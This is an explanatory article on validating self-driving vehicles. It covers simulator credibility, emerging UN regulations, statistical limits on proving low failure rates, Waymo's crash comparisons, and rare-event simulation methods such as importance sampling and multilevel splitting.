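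The simulated TTC of 1.11 seconds in the scenario with the child therefore means the real value is probably at least 0.86 seconds. The requirement is one second, so the real vehicle could fail despite the simulated pass, and the team should run that scenario on the closed road. A simulated result of 1.25 seconds or more would meet the requirement at this level of confidence. However, the 95 per cent is an average across scenarios, so the margin could be right almost every time on dry asphalt but wrong half the time on a rare surface.

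Matched runs can also make an estimate of average performance more precise. Sim2Val, another method that Lambertenghi and colleagues cite, uses a statistical technique called control variates. In its simplest form, the estimate is

R = r + β(S − s)

where r is the average result of the matched real runs, s is the average of their simulated counterparts, and S is the average of a much larger set of simulated runs. The factor β is the change in the real result that goes with a change of one unit in the simulated result.

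Suppose that in 40 matched runs the shuttle stops an average of 3.1 metres from the dummy on the road and 3.6 metres from it in simulation. Across 10,000 simulated runs, the average is 4.2 metres, so the 40 scenarios were harder than usual. If β is 0.9, the estimate for the real shuttle across all the scenarios is 3.1 + 0.9 × (4.2 − 3.6), or 3.64 metres.

The benefit depends on how closely the simulated and real results correlate. With a correlation of 0.9, the 40 matched runs are about as informative as 210 real runs alone, but with a correlation of 0.3 they are only about as informative as 44. The calculation assumes that the 40 scenarios are a random sample of the 10,000. An average stopping gap also gives little information about rare failures.

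After the check, the team records the conditions in which it can rely on the simulator. For the shuttle, these might be dry and wet asphalt, speeds of 10 to 30 km/h, daylight, one pedestrian and the current software. Leaves, ice and darkness are outside these limits until somebody tests them. The UN's guidelines on its New Assessment/Test Method for automated driving recommend that manufacturers justify any use of a simulator beyond the scenarios in which they validated it.

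The team also has to review the limits when the system or the simulator changes. A new camera may invalidate the evidence about detection without affecting the evidence about brakes. Even an improvement to the simulator can make it less accurate in some conditions, so the team has to work out which earlier comparisons still apply.

### What researchers have measured

In an October 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that published research seldom follows the whole path from sensor signals to verdicts. They searched a large database for English-language work since 2018, which returned 4,195 publications. They kept 235 after excluding those that were off topic or lacked verifiable peer review.

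Of these, 179 (76 per cent) try to reduce the gap, and 76 of those 179 also measure it. The other 56 only measure it. Camera, lidar and radar data get the most attention. No study focuses mainly on localisation, although an error in the shuttle's estimate of its own position could easily make it stop in the wrong place.

About 94 per cent of the studies report a validation or measurement procedure, and 132 studies include a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. But the studies usually use only one or two kinds of measurement, as this table shows.

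| What the study measures | Studies |
|---|---:|
| Sensor signals or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

A study can appear in more than one row. Only 61 studies report measurements from at least two rows, 9 from at least three rows, and 3 from all four. Just 8 studies report pass-fail or disengagement rates, which are the closest to what is needed for the shuttle's table of verdicts.

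These counts don't measure quality. Collisions may be irrelevant to a study of how lidar beams scatter in spray, and using three kinds of measurement doesn't prove that a difference in the images caused a different verdict. The review also leaves out industrial reports, so companies may have better unpublished comparisons. Outsiders can seldom reuse the academic work, because 188 of the 235 studies report no public code, data or other material.

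Some experiments have run the same driving system both in simulation and on a physical vehicle. Stocco and colleagues compared a small physical car with its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its surroundings. Fremont and colleagues specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones with a real vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude from such work that failures found in simulation may transfer only partly to the physical vehicle. Other experiments have found that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system.

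The review doesn't combine these experiments into an overall transfer rate, the share of simulated failures that also occur on the physical vehicle. Such a rate would be hard to use because it would mix different vehicles, simulators and ways of choosing scenarios. It also wouldn't measure false confidence, which arises when the simulator misses real failures. In the shuttle's table, two of eight simulated failures transfer, a rate of 25 per cent, but the rate would be the same if the simulator had missed 80 real failures instead of eight.

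Using several simulators hasn't solved the problem of checking results against reality. The digital siblings project combines predictions from more than one simulator, but its developers judged the results against a digital twin of a small-scale car. That experiment can show whether the combination predicts the twin well, but someone still has to compare its predictions with the behavior of a full-size car on a road.

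### What the credibility rules require

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations has prepared two parallel texts on automated driving because its members work under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Under the 1998 agreement, whose parties include the United States, each country decides how to bring a Global Technical Regulation into its own law. The forum scheduled votes on both texts for June 2026.

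Draft Regulation No. 185, the text for the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. The agreement's administrative committee submitted it to the UN Secretary-General on 28 July 2026, and the UN issued a notice of the submission on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object within six months of the notice, so the earliest it can be adopted is the end of January 2027.

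UN News (2026) reports that the regulation requires manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria". According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft global text similarly requires simulation toolchains to be credible and well understood, and authorities would judge whether the test environments are suitable. A toolchain is the full set of connected programs and models behind a simulated result.

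According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft calls for manufacturers to document a toolchain's assumptions, limitations and uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors and explain discrepancies. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and benefits if the law requires more of it. A proposed amendment from June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would add an explicit duty to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations. These duties closely match the written claim and limits of use in the shuttle's check.

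The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents American carmakers, supports the global text overall but objects to its credibility requirements. It calls them "extremely prescriptive" because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. It also complains that they set no clear benchmark for how much validation is enough.

The second complaint is more serious, though no single benchmark would suit every test, because an error of a tenth of a second can reverse the verdict of one test without affecting another. It would be more workable to require the manufacturer to state an acceptable rate of missed failures for each claim before it runs the matched tests, and to let the authority challenge that figure. The UN's working group has drafted a guidance document with examples to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules. It covers simulation credibility,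 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

Credibility rules already exist for road vehicles. European Union Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, sets criteria for assessing validation results from virtual toolchains. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) adds guidance on how to carry out the assessment. United Nations Regulation No. 171, which covers driver-assistance systems that a human driver supervises, also has an annex of credibility principles.

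In October 2022, the Dutch vehicle authority and the EU's Joint Research Centre began a trial with the software company Siemens to find out how the European framework works in practice. They applied each step of the framework to automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. This was a sensible first case because matched tests are much easier at low speeds on a confined site than on a motorway.

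In the US Department of Defense's accreditation process, an official certifies that a model and its data are acceptable for a specific use, based on evidence from verification and validation of the model. For example, an official might accredit a drone model for predicting how far the drone can fly but not for predicting whether its camera will find a hidden vehicle. Using the model for the second purpose would require more evidence and a new decision.

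The global text will have no legal force for American road vehicles until the US government acts. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of an endorsed regulation. A country that decides it can't do so must notify the UN forum and give its reasons.

Regulators also want to extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules. At a workshop in May 2026, most participants favoured building on the credibility text for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), they still had to agree on how to treat uncertainty, how large safety margins should be, which credibility levels to define and what skills auditors need.

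## How much testing a claim about failure rates needs

Even a perfectly credible simulator shows only what the shuttle does in the scenarios its testers choose. To claim that the shuttle fails on fewer than one trip in 1,000, the testers also need to count failures over a known number of representative trips. Even if they count none, the true failure rate may be well above zero.

### What a clean record shows

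Suppose the shuttle fails on a share p of its trips, and each trip is an independent chance to fail. The probability of n trips without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the probability p of failure on each trip is 0.001, the probability of 3,000 trips without failure is about e⁻³, or 5 per cent. A shuttle with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to complete them all without failure. Testers therefore treat 3/n as the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after n trips, miles or hours without failure.

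The true rate may be far below this limit. The 95 per cent means that a shuttle with a rate above the limit would have less than a 5 per cent chance of such a good record. It isn't the probability that the rate is below the limit. One failure in n trips raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. With one failure, the claim of one in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trips instead of 3,000.

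### Applying the rule to road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

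It takes much longer to show that the cars are better than human drivers, because testers then have to tell two similar rates apart. If H is the human rate and the cars' rate is lower by a fraction A, the required distance is roughly

n = (1 − A)H × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (AH))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent, and the 0.842 sets an 80 per cent chance that cars which really are this much better will pass the test. Halving A more than quadruples the distance. Showing a 20 per cent improvement takes 11 billion miles, and showing a 5 per cent improvement takes 215 billion. Less serious outcomes are more common, so testing claims about them takes much less driving.

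| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | Miles without a failure to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The US traffic death rate rose to 1.38 per 100 million vehicle miles in 2021 and fell to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.10, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 272 million miles without a death, almost the same distance as in 2016. Showing a 20 per cent improvement would take 11.2 billion miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance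 without a death to 303 million miles, but the first quarter usually has the lowest rate of the year.

Larger improvements take fewer miles to show. At the 2025 rate, a fleet with half the human death rate needs about 1.8 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of proving that it is better, and a fleet with a tenth of the human rate needs about 430 million. These figures come from exact probabilities because the formula is unreliable when only a few deaths are expected.

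### Why very low rates are out of reach

Aviation software has far stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. By comparison, the American road death rate is one death in 3.6 million hours of driving at 25 miles an hour. On average, one copy of the system would take 1.14 million years to fail once, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure.

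Reliability growth models, which project how much rarer failures will become as engineers fix bugs, do not necessarily avoid this wait. Butler and Finelli at NASA fitted such a model to an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. The projected trend reaches the target after 23 fixes, but at ten inputs a second, the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

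They also rejected the shortcut of assuming that a program and its backup fail independently. Suppose each fails in one hour out of 100,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers who work separately can still make the same mistakes, and no practical experiment can confirm independence at such low rates.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure. Averaged over the rates that remain plausible, the probability that the system survives another s hours is t/(t + s). Even after a billion hours without a failure, the observer could therefore give the system only a 50% chance of surviving the next billion.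 Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence of good development practice could make up for so much missing test time.

Neither paper rules out highly reliable software. An aircraft controller might meet its reliability target from the first day, but nobody could establish this by watching it run.

### What the calculation assumes

The 3/n rule assumes that each of the 3,000 trips succeeds or fails independently of the others. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop this assumption and add a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed. If this probability is 0.9 for the shuttle, perhaps because mud stays on a camera until somebody cleans it, failures come in streaks of ten on average. For the same overall failure rate, streaks then start a tenth as often as independent failures would occur. A shuttle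 that fails on one trip in 1,000 therefore has a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 clean trips, compared with 5 per cent if failures were independent. The upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 clean trips rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

The test trips must also resemble the trips made in service. If only 60 of the 3,000 were in snow, the limit for snowy trips is 3/60, or 5 per cent. A town with more snow couldn't rely on the overall figure of 0.1 per cent.

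A safety driver makes failures harder to count. If the driver brakes before the shuttle does, testers have to work out whether the shuttle would have stopped by itself. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a safety monitor that can overrule the driving software. If the monitor intervenes and nobody gets hurt, the intervention may have been unnecessary. To find out, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on their model of how other road users would have behaved.

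### What a software update does to the evidence

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software, and calls for some road testing of every version. If the rule is applied strictly, an update resets n to zero, because a change that fixes one fault can introduce another.

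Frequent updates make this testing very hard to complete. If a fleet drives 5 million miles between updates, a version with no deaths supports an upper limit of 60 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than 50 times the human rate. The fleet may drive billions of miles in total without any one version coming near 272 million.

Engineers who change a screen message can keep some of their earlier evidence about the brakes if they state how sure they are that the update did no harm. Suppose the shuttle's team was 95 per cent confident in the old version and is 90 per cent confident that the new one is at least as safe. If the two judgements are independent, and the team assumes the worst for the remaining 10 per cent, its confidence in the new version is at least 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent. Salako and Muhammad cite more developed methods that carry evidence across a change in a similar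 way. All of them need an argument that the change didn't make the system worse, and that argument can't come from the miles driven before the change.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the test results. An assessor can base the prior on evidence from simulation, component tests and earlier products. But *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact prior, and assessors can rarely justify a complete one.

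Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of the assessor, who states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most ε". The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

For a test without failures, finding the worst prior is easy. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the higher rate that the claim must rule out. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, where a good vehicle is least likely to have a clean record. It puts the rest just above p, where a vehicle that breaks the claim is most likely to have one. After n clean miles, confidence in the claim is at least

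C = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Solving for n gives

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

The next table applies this to road deaths. The claim is that the fleet's death rate is no higher than 1.10 per 100 million miles, and ε is a tenth of that rate.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---:|---:|
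| 10% | 519 million |
| 50% | 297 million |
| 80% | 157 million |
| 90% | 75 million |
| 94% | 19 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts at 90 per cent needs just over a quarter of the 272 million miles that the 3/n rule requires. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that a reduction like this could make road testing feasible for a developer that already has strong evidence. One who starts at 50 per cent needs slightly more miles than the rule requires.

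The last row shows the main weakness, which is that an assessor with a prior confidence of 95 per cent needs no test miles, because the claim follows from the prior alone. Most of the dispute about safety is then about the evidence for the prior. If that evidence comes from a simulator that makes wet leaves too grippy, the prior will contain the same error. The prior must also concern a vehicle much better than the claim requires. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident only that the rate is at least a tenth below the human one, the required distance rises from 75 million miles to 679 million.

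A single death during the test greatly reduces the confidence that assessors can claim. The worst prior could put all of θ on a rate of exactly zero, which one death rules out, so confidence in the claim would fall to zero. To avoid this, assessors also state a lowest believable rate. If they set it at a hundredth of the human rate, one death during the 75-million-mile test still cuts the guaranteed confidence from 95 to 17 per cent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to tests with failures, which matters because systems that use AI fail in operation.

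Salako and Muhammad show that when a monitor's log doesn't distinguish between types of failure, seemingly cautious ways of using it can lead to dangerously optimistic claims about the monitor. In their invented example, a monitor made 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers, but a coarse log might record only four failures. They also acknowledge that a monitor's successive decisions are, at best, only approximately independent.

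### Where fleet evidence stands in 2026

One company, Waymo, now has enough driverless mileage for some of these comparisons. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

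| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo crashes | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance can't plausibly explain gaps of this size. The evidence varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96 per cent and those involving pedestrians by 93 per cent, but front-to-rear injury crashes fell by 48 per cent. Waymo had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected at the human rate, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

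Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached similar results by a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often, though the second difference could be due to chance. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate.

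**Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion.** Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistical test of fatal crashes, so it reports deaths only within the broader categories. Its total is almost exactly the 272 million miles from the 3/n rule, but its record isn't free of deaths. *Data*, a newspaper report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them.

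The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's counts, because it includes freeways and counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues' data are a closer match. In the areas they studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. A fleet with that rate would average 1.1 involvements in 50 million miles and would have about a one in three chance of having none, so the lack of fatal crashes in the study is weak evidence of a lower rate.

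At the same rate, about six involvements would be expected over 271.3 million miles. By the limits given earlier, a fleet with one involvement would have a significantly lower rate, because its limit of 4.7 is below six, but a fleet with two would not, because its limit is 6.3. One extra crash could therefore reverse the result, even if a motorcyclist caused it. The benchmark is also rough, because it comes from earlier years and a different mix of streets.

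Waymo's totals combine data from many software releases. Waymo defends this by saying that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that it judges each new release separately before using it. This is reasonable for measuring what the service has done so far. For judging the next release, the record is mainly evidence that Waymo's process for developing and checking software has worked. Teoh and colleagues offer some support for this. Earlier studies of Waymo and its predecessor at Google found crash rates 55 and 64 per cent below the human rate, which suggests that safety held up as the software changed.

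### Objections to the human baseline

The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a machine could beat it and still drive worse than a careful person. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a vehicle safe. Waymo defends the comparison on the grounds that it measures the effect of replacing the driving that now takes place, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It uses a simulated model of an attentive driver to test against the stricter standard. Both comparisons are legitimate, but Waymo's crash statistics only show how its vehicles compare with average driving.

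Waymo's cars are also newer than most. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, therefore compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than these newer cars and 92 per cent fewer than human-driven cars overall, so vehicle age explains little of the difference.

Differences in reporting are harder to remove. Companies must report very minor contacts, while about 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises its human benchmark for injuries to correct for this, though that share may vary between cities. Without the correction, the 82 per cent reduction would shrink to about 74 per cent. Waymo doesn't make this correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, where the reductions are at least as large.

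Empty cars also lower the injury count, because they have no occupants to injure. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymos in police-reportable crashes were empty. The reduction in injuries therefore overstates any advantage in driving skill. Waymo's best reply is that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Waymo's cars and human drivers may still use different kinds of streets, in ways that the data can't correct for. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the same sample happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human ones. Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can tell how much of the difference in crash rates comes from the roads. Waymo's adjustment for location probably removes part of this effect, but the company has no suitable data to adjust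 for time of day, and its current cities have almost no snow.

None of these objections seems large enough to account for an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes. But the result applies only to Waymo's cars in the places where they have driven. Outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most of its competitors, because American companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and few besides Waymo publish enough mileage data.

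## Searching for rare failures and estimating their probability

A fleet can't drive enough miles to measure a very low failure rate, but a simulator can produce dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) defines three tasks for which engineers use simulators. Falsification searches for any case in which the system breaks a stated safety requirement. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability in ordinary service. Failure probability estimation estimates the combined probability of all failures.

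In symbols, x lists everything the simulator varies during one run, such as the child's movements and the errors in the lidar data at each step. The probability density of x in ordinary service is p(x), and F is the set of all x that make the system fail. The tasks are then to

- find any x in F
- find the x in F with the largest p(x)
- calculate P = ∫_F p(x) dx

Suppose a search finds that the shuttle loses track of a child who steps out, turns back and steps out again. The engineers can repair the fault without knowing how often children do this. But they must find the most likely failures to decide what to repair first, and estimate P to tell the town how often the shuttle will fail. Most methods for all three tasks treat the system as a black box, so testers need its inputs and outputs but not its code.

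### Searching for failures

If one run in ten million fails, random runs will seldom find a failure, and a plain "pass" doesn't show which direction to search in. Testers therefore score each run by how close it came to failing. For the rule that time to collision (TTC) must stay at or above one second, the natural score is

ρ = minimum TTC − 1

Engineers call this score the robustness, and a negative score means failure. The shuttle's earlier run with a minimum TTC of 1.11 seconds scores 0.11, and the run with 0.83 seconds scores −0.17.

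An optimisation algorithm can then search for low scores. It might start with 100 random versions of the scenario, keep the ten with the lowest scores, make small changes to the child's position, speed and timing, and run the new versions. After enough rounds the score may fall below zero. But if the shuttle fails only when the child turns back, the algorithm may never find the failure by making small changes to a straight path.

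Scores for combined rules can also misdirect the search. One rule in the survey by Corso and colleagues forbids two aircraft from being within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Its robustness score at any moment is the larger of the two margins. If the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, the margins are 1,500 and 50 feet, so the score is 1,500 and closing the vertical gap doesn't lower it. Rescaling the distances helps, but testers may not know the ranges of those distances beforehand.

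An unrestricted search can find failures that depend on absurd events, such as a child running at 15 metres a second. **Adaptive stress testing** discourages these. A reinforcement-learning algorithm chooses a disturbance at each step of the run, and it earns a reward if the system fails and a higher one if the disturbances were plausible. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier use of the idea on a self-driving car. The algorithm controlled a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors, and earned a reward when the car hit the pedestrian.

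The survey gives a simple version of the objective, which is to minimise

c(x) − λp(x)

where c(x) is the safety score and the tester picks λ. If λ is too small, the search returns absurd failures, and if it is too large, the search settles for ordinary driving in which nothing goes wrong.

Accounting for likelihood can change which failure the search finds. Suppose the shuttle leaves its lane once its position errors add up to 5 over 25 steps, and each error has a standard normal distribution. A single error of 5 is enough, but so are 25 errors of 0.2 in the same direction. The sequence of small errors has a probability density about 160,000 times that of the sequence with a single large error. Engineers who tested only large errors would miss the more likely failure.

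Learning algorithms struggle with rare failures because they learn little from uneventful runs. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) let a neural network steer the eight cars nearest to a simulated self-driving car and rewarded it for each crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The researchers then discarded every step when a crash was not imminent, which removed 99.3 per cent of the data, and the network learned to cause crashes, including one in which three cars boxed in the self-driving car.

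The system may not be at fault in crashes like that. Some researchers penalise simulated drivers who break traffic laws, which removes many crashes that no system could avoid. A search may also keep returning variations of one failure, such as the most likely or the first it found, and never reach the others. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that it is trivial to show that a car in city traffic can fail somehow. How often it fails matters more when deciding whether to deploy it.

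### The cost of plain simulation

The obvious way to estimate P is to draw conditions at random from p(x), run the simulator N times and divide the number of failures by N. The relative error of this estimate (its standard error divided by P) is

√((1 − P) / (PN))

For a relative error of 10 per cent, N must be about 100/P. That many runs produce about 100 failures, and a random count of 100 typically varies by about 10. The 3/n rule requires fewer runs because it gives only an upper limit.

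Estimating a failure probability of one in a billion with a 10 per cent error takes 100 billion simulation runs. Estimating a probability of one in ten million with the same error still takes a billion runs, and a single simulator would need more than 600 years to complete them at 20 seconds each.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost by simulating dangerous cases more often than they occur, then weighting the results to recover the true probability. The tester draws x from a different distribution, q(x), that favours dangerous conditions. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the integral unchanged:

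P = ∫_F p(x) dx = ∫_F [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from q, in which each failed run counts as its weight, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and each passed run counts as zero. The estimate is therefore the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by N.

For example, suppose a child is in the shuttle's lane on one trip in 100,000, and the testers put a child in half of their 10,000 simulated trips. Each failure with a child present gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or one in 50,000. If 40 of the trips with a child fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 40/50,000 divided by 10,000, or one failure in 12.5 million trips.

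The ideal q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in real service. Every weight would then equal P, so one run would give P exactly, but the tester would have to know P already to construct this q.

A case with one disturbance shows how much a good choice can save. Suppose the shuttle fails whenever a standard normal disturbance exceeds 5. The probability is about 2.9 in 10 million, so plain sampling needs about 350 million runs for a 10 per cent error. The tester instead draws from a normal distribution centred on 5, which makes about half the runs fail. The weight is

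w(x) = e^(12.5 − 5x)

A draw of 4.6 isn't a failure, so it counts as zero. A draw of 5.2 counts as 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, and a draw of 5.9 counts as 4.1 × 10⁻⁸, because ordinary conditions produce values that large much less often.

The number of runs needed depends on the variance of one run's result, which is the average squared result minus P². The average squared result is e²⁵ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 10, or about 5.5 × 10⁻¹³, which is 6.68 P². The variance is therefore 5.68 P², and a relative error of 10 per cent requires N = 5.68/0.01, or about 570 runs. Ordinary simulation would need roughly 600,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

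### When the sampler misses a failure region

Suppose the shuttle also fails when the disturbance is below −5, perhaps because an error to the left is as dangerous as one to the right. The true probability doubles to 5.7 in 10 million. But a sampler centred on 5 draws a value below −5 only about once in 10²³ runs, so the 570 runs will still give an estimate of about 2.9 in 10 million, half the true value, with an estimated error of about 10 per cent.

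More runs make the estimate more misleading to a tester who looks only at the spread of the results. After a million runs, the estimated error falls to about a quarter of one per cent, but the estimate is still half the true value.

The formula is still correct on average. If a draw below −5 ever happened, its weight would be more than 10¹⁶, enough to make up for all the runs that missed the region. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. With any realistic number of runs, the estimate settles on the probability of the region the sampler covers, and the usual error estimate looks reassuring.

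A tester who knows about both regions can easily correct the estimate by drawing half the runs from a distribution centred on 5 and half from one centred on −5. This again takes about 570 runs. With a real driving system, nobody knows beforehand how many regions there are or where they lie.

### Methods that adapt to the system

Testers usually can't choose a good sampling distribution q by hand, so they use early runs to guide later ones. In the **cross-entropy method**, the tester starts with ordinary conditions, picks out the most dangerous runs, and shifts q towards them. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) usually treated the worst 1 to 20 per cent of runs as the target for the next round.

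If failures occur only when the disturbance exceeds 5, and the worst tenth of the runs sets the target, the first target is 1.28. Disturbances beyond it average 1.75, so the second round uses a distribution centred on 1.75. Later rounds weight the runs to match ordinary conditions and move the centre to about 3.32, 4.80 and finally 5.19. A last set of runs from that final distribution is used to estimate the failure probability.

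If there are two regions, a single normal distribution can't cover both, so the method may drift towards one. Arief and colleagues saw this in a two-dimensional test problem whose true answer they could calculate. A simple cross-entropy sampler found one region and underestimated the probability by about 50 per cent, even though its estimated relative error was usually below 5 per cent. A mixture of two normal distributions did well, but the researchers had chosen a problem with two important regions. In a five-dimensional problem where failures lay in every direction from the centre, even a mixture of 75 distributions underestimated the probability.

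**Multilevel splitting** divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. Instead of waiting for the disturbance to exceed 5, the tester estimates how often it exceeds 1.28, then how often a run beyond 1.28 also exceeds 2.33, and so on through 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Each of these six steps has a probability of one in ten, and the last step to 5 has a probability of 0.287. Their product is

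0.1⁶ × 0.287 = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷

At each level, the program copies the runs that got through, makes small random changes to the copies and keeps those that remain beyond the level. If all the runs at a level were independent, reaching a 10 per cent error would take about 40,000 runs in total. That is 70 times as many as with the hand-picked sampler, but the tester didn't need to know where the failures were. Real applications need more runs because copies resemble their originals and so aren't independent. The method can also miss a failure region if none of the runs that would have led to it get through an early level. In the two-dimensional test, splitting underestimated the probability by 30 to 40 per cent.

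**Neural bridge sampling**, from Sinha and colleagues, replaces the hard levels with gradual weights. A failed run has a weight of 1, and a run that passes by a margin m has a weight of e^(−βm). A run that passes by 0.1 seconds of TTC therefore has a weight of 0.37 when β is 10 and 0.00005 when β is 100. The algorithm increases β in stages, so the samples move gradually from ordinary conditions to failures. It uses the slope of the safety score to choose which way to move them.

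To estimate the change in probability between two stages, the method compares samples from both with an intermediate "bridge" distribution. This works best when the stages overlap, so a neural network first transforms the samples to give the two stages similar distributions. In theory, under ideal conditions, the number of runs needed grows with the square of the logarithm of the failure probability. Estimating a probability of one in ten million then takes about 36 per cent more runs than estimating one in a million, while plain sampling needs ten times as many.

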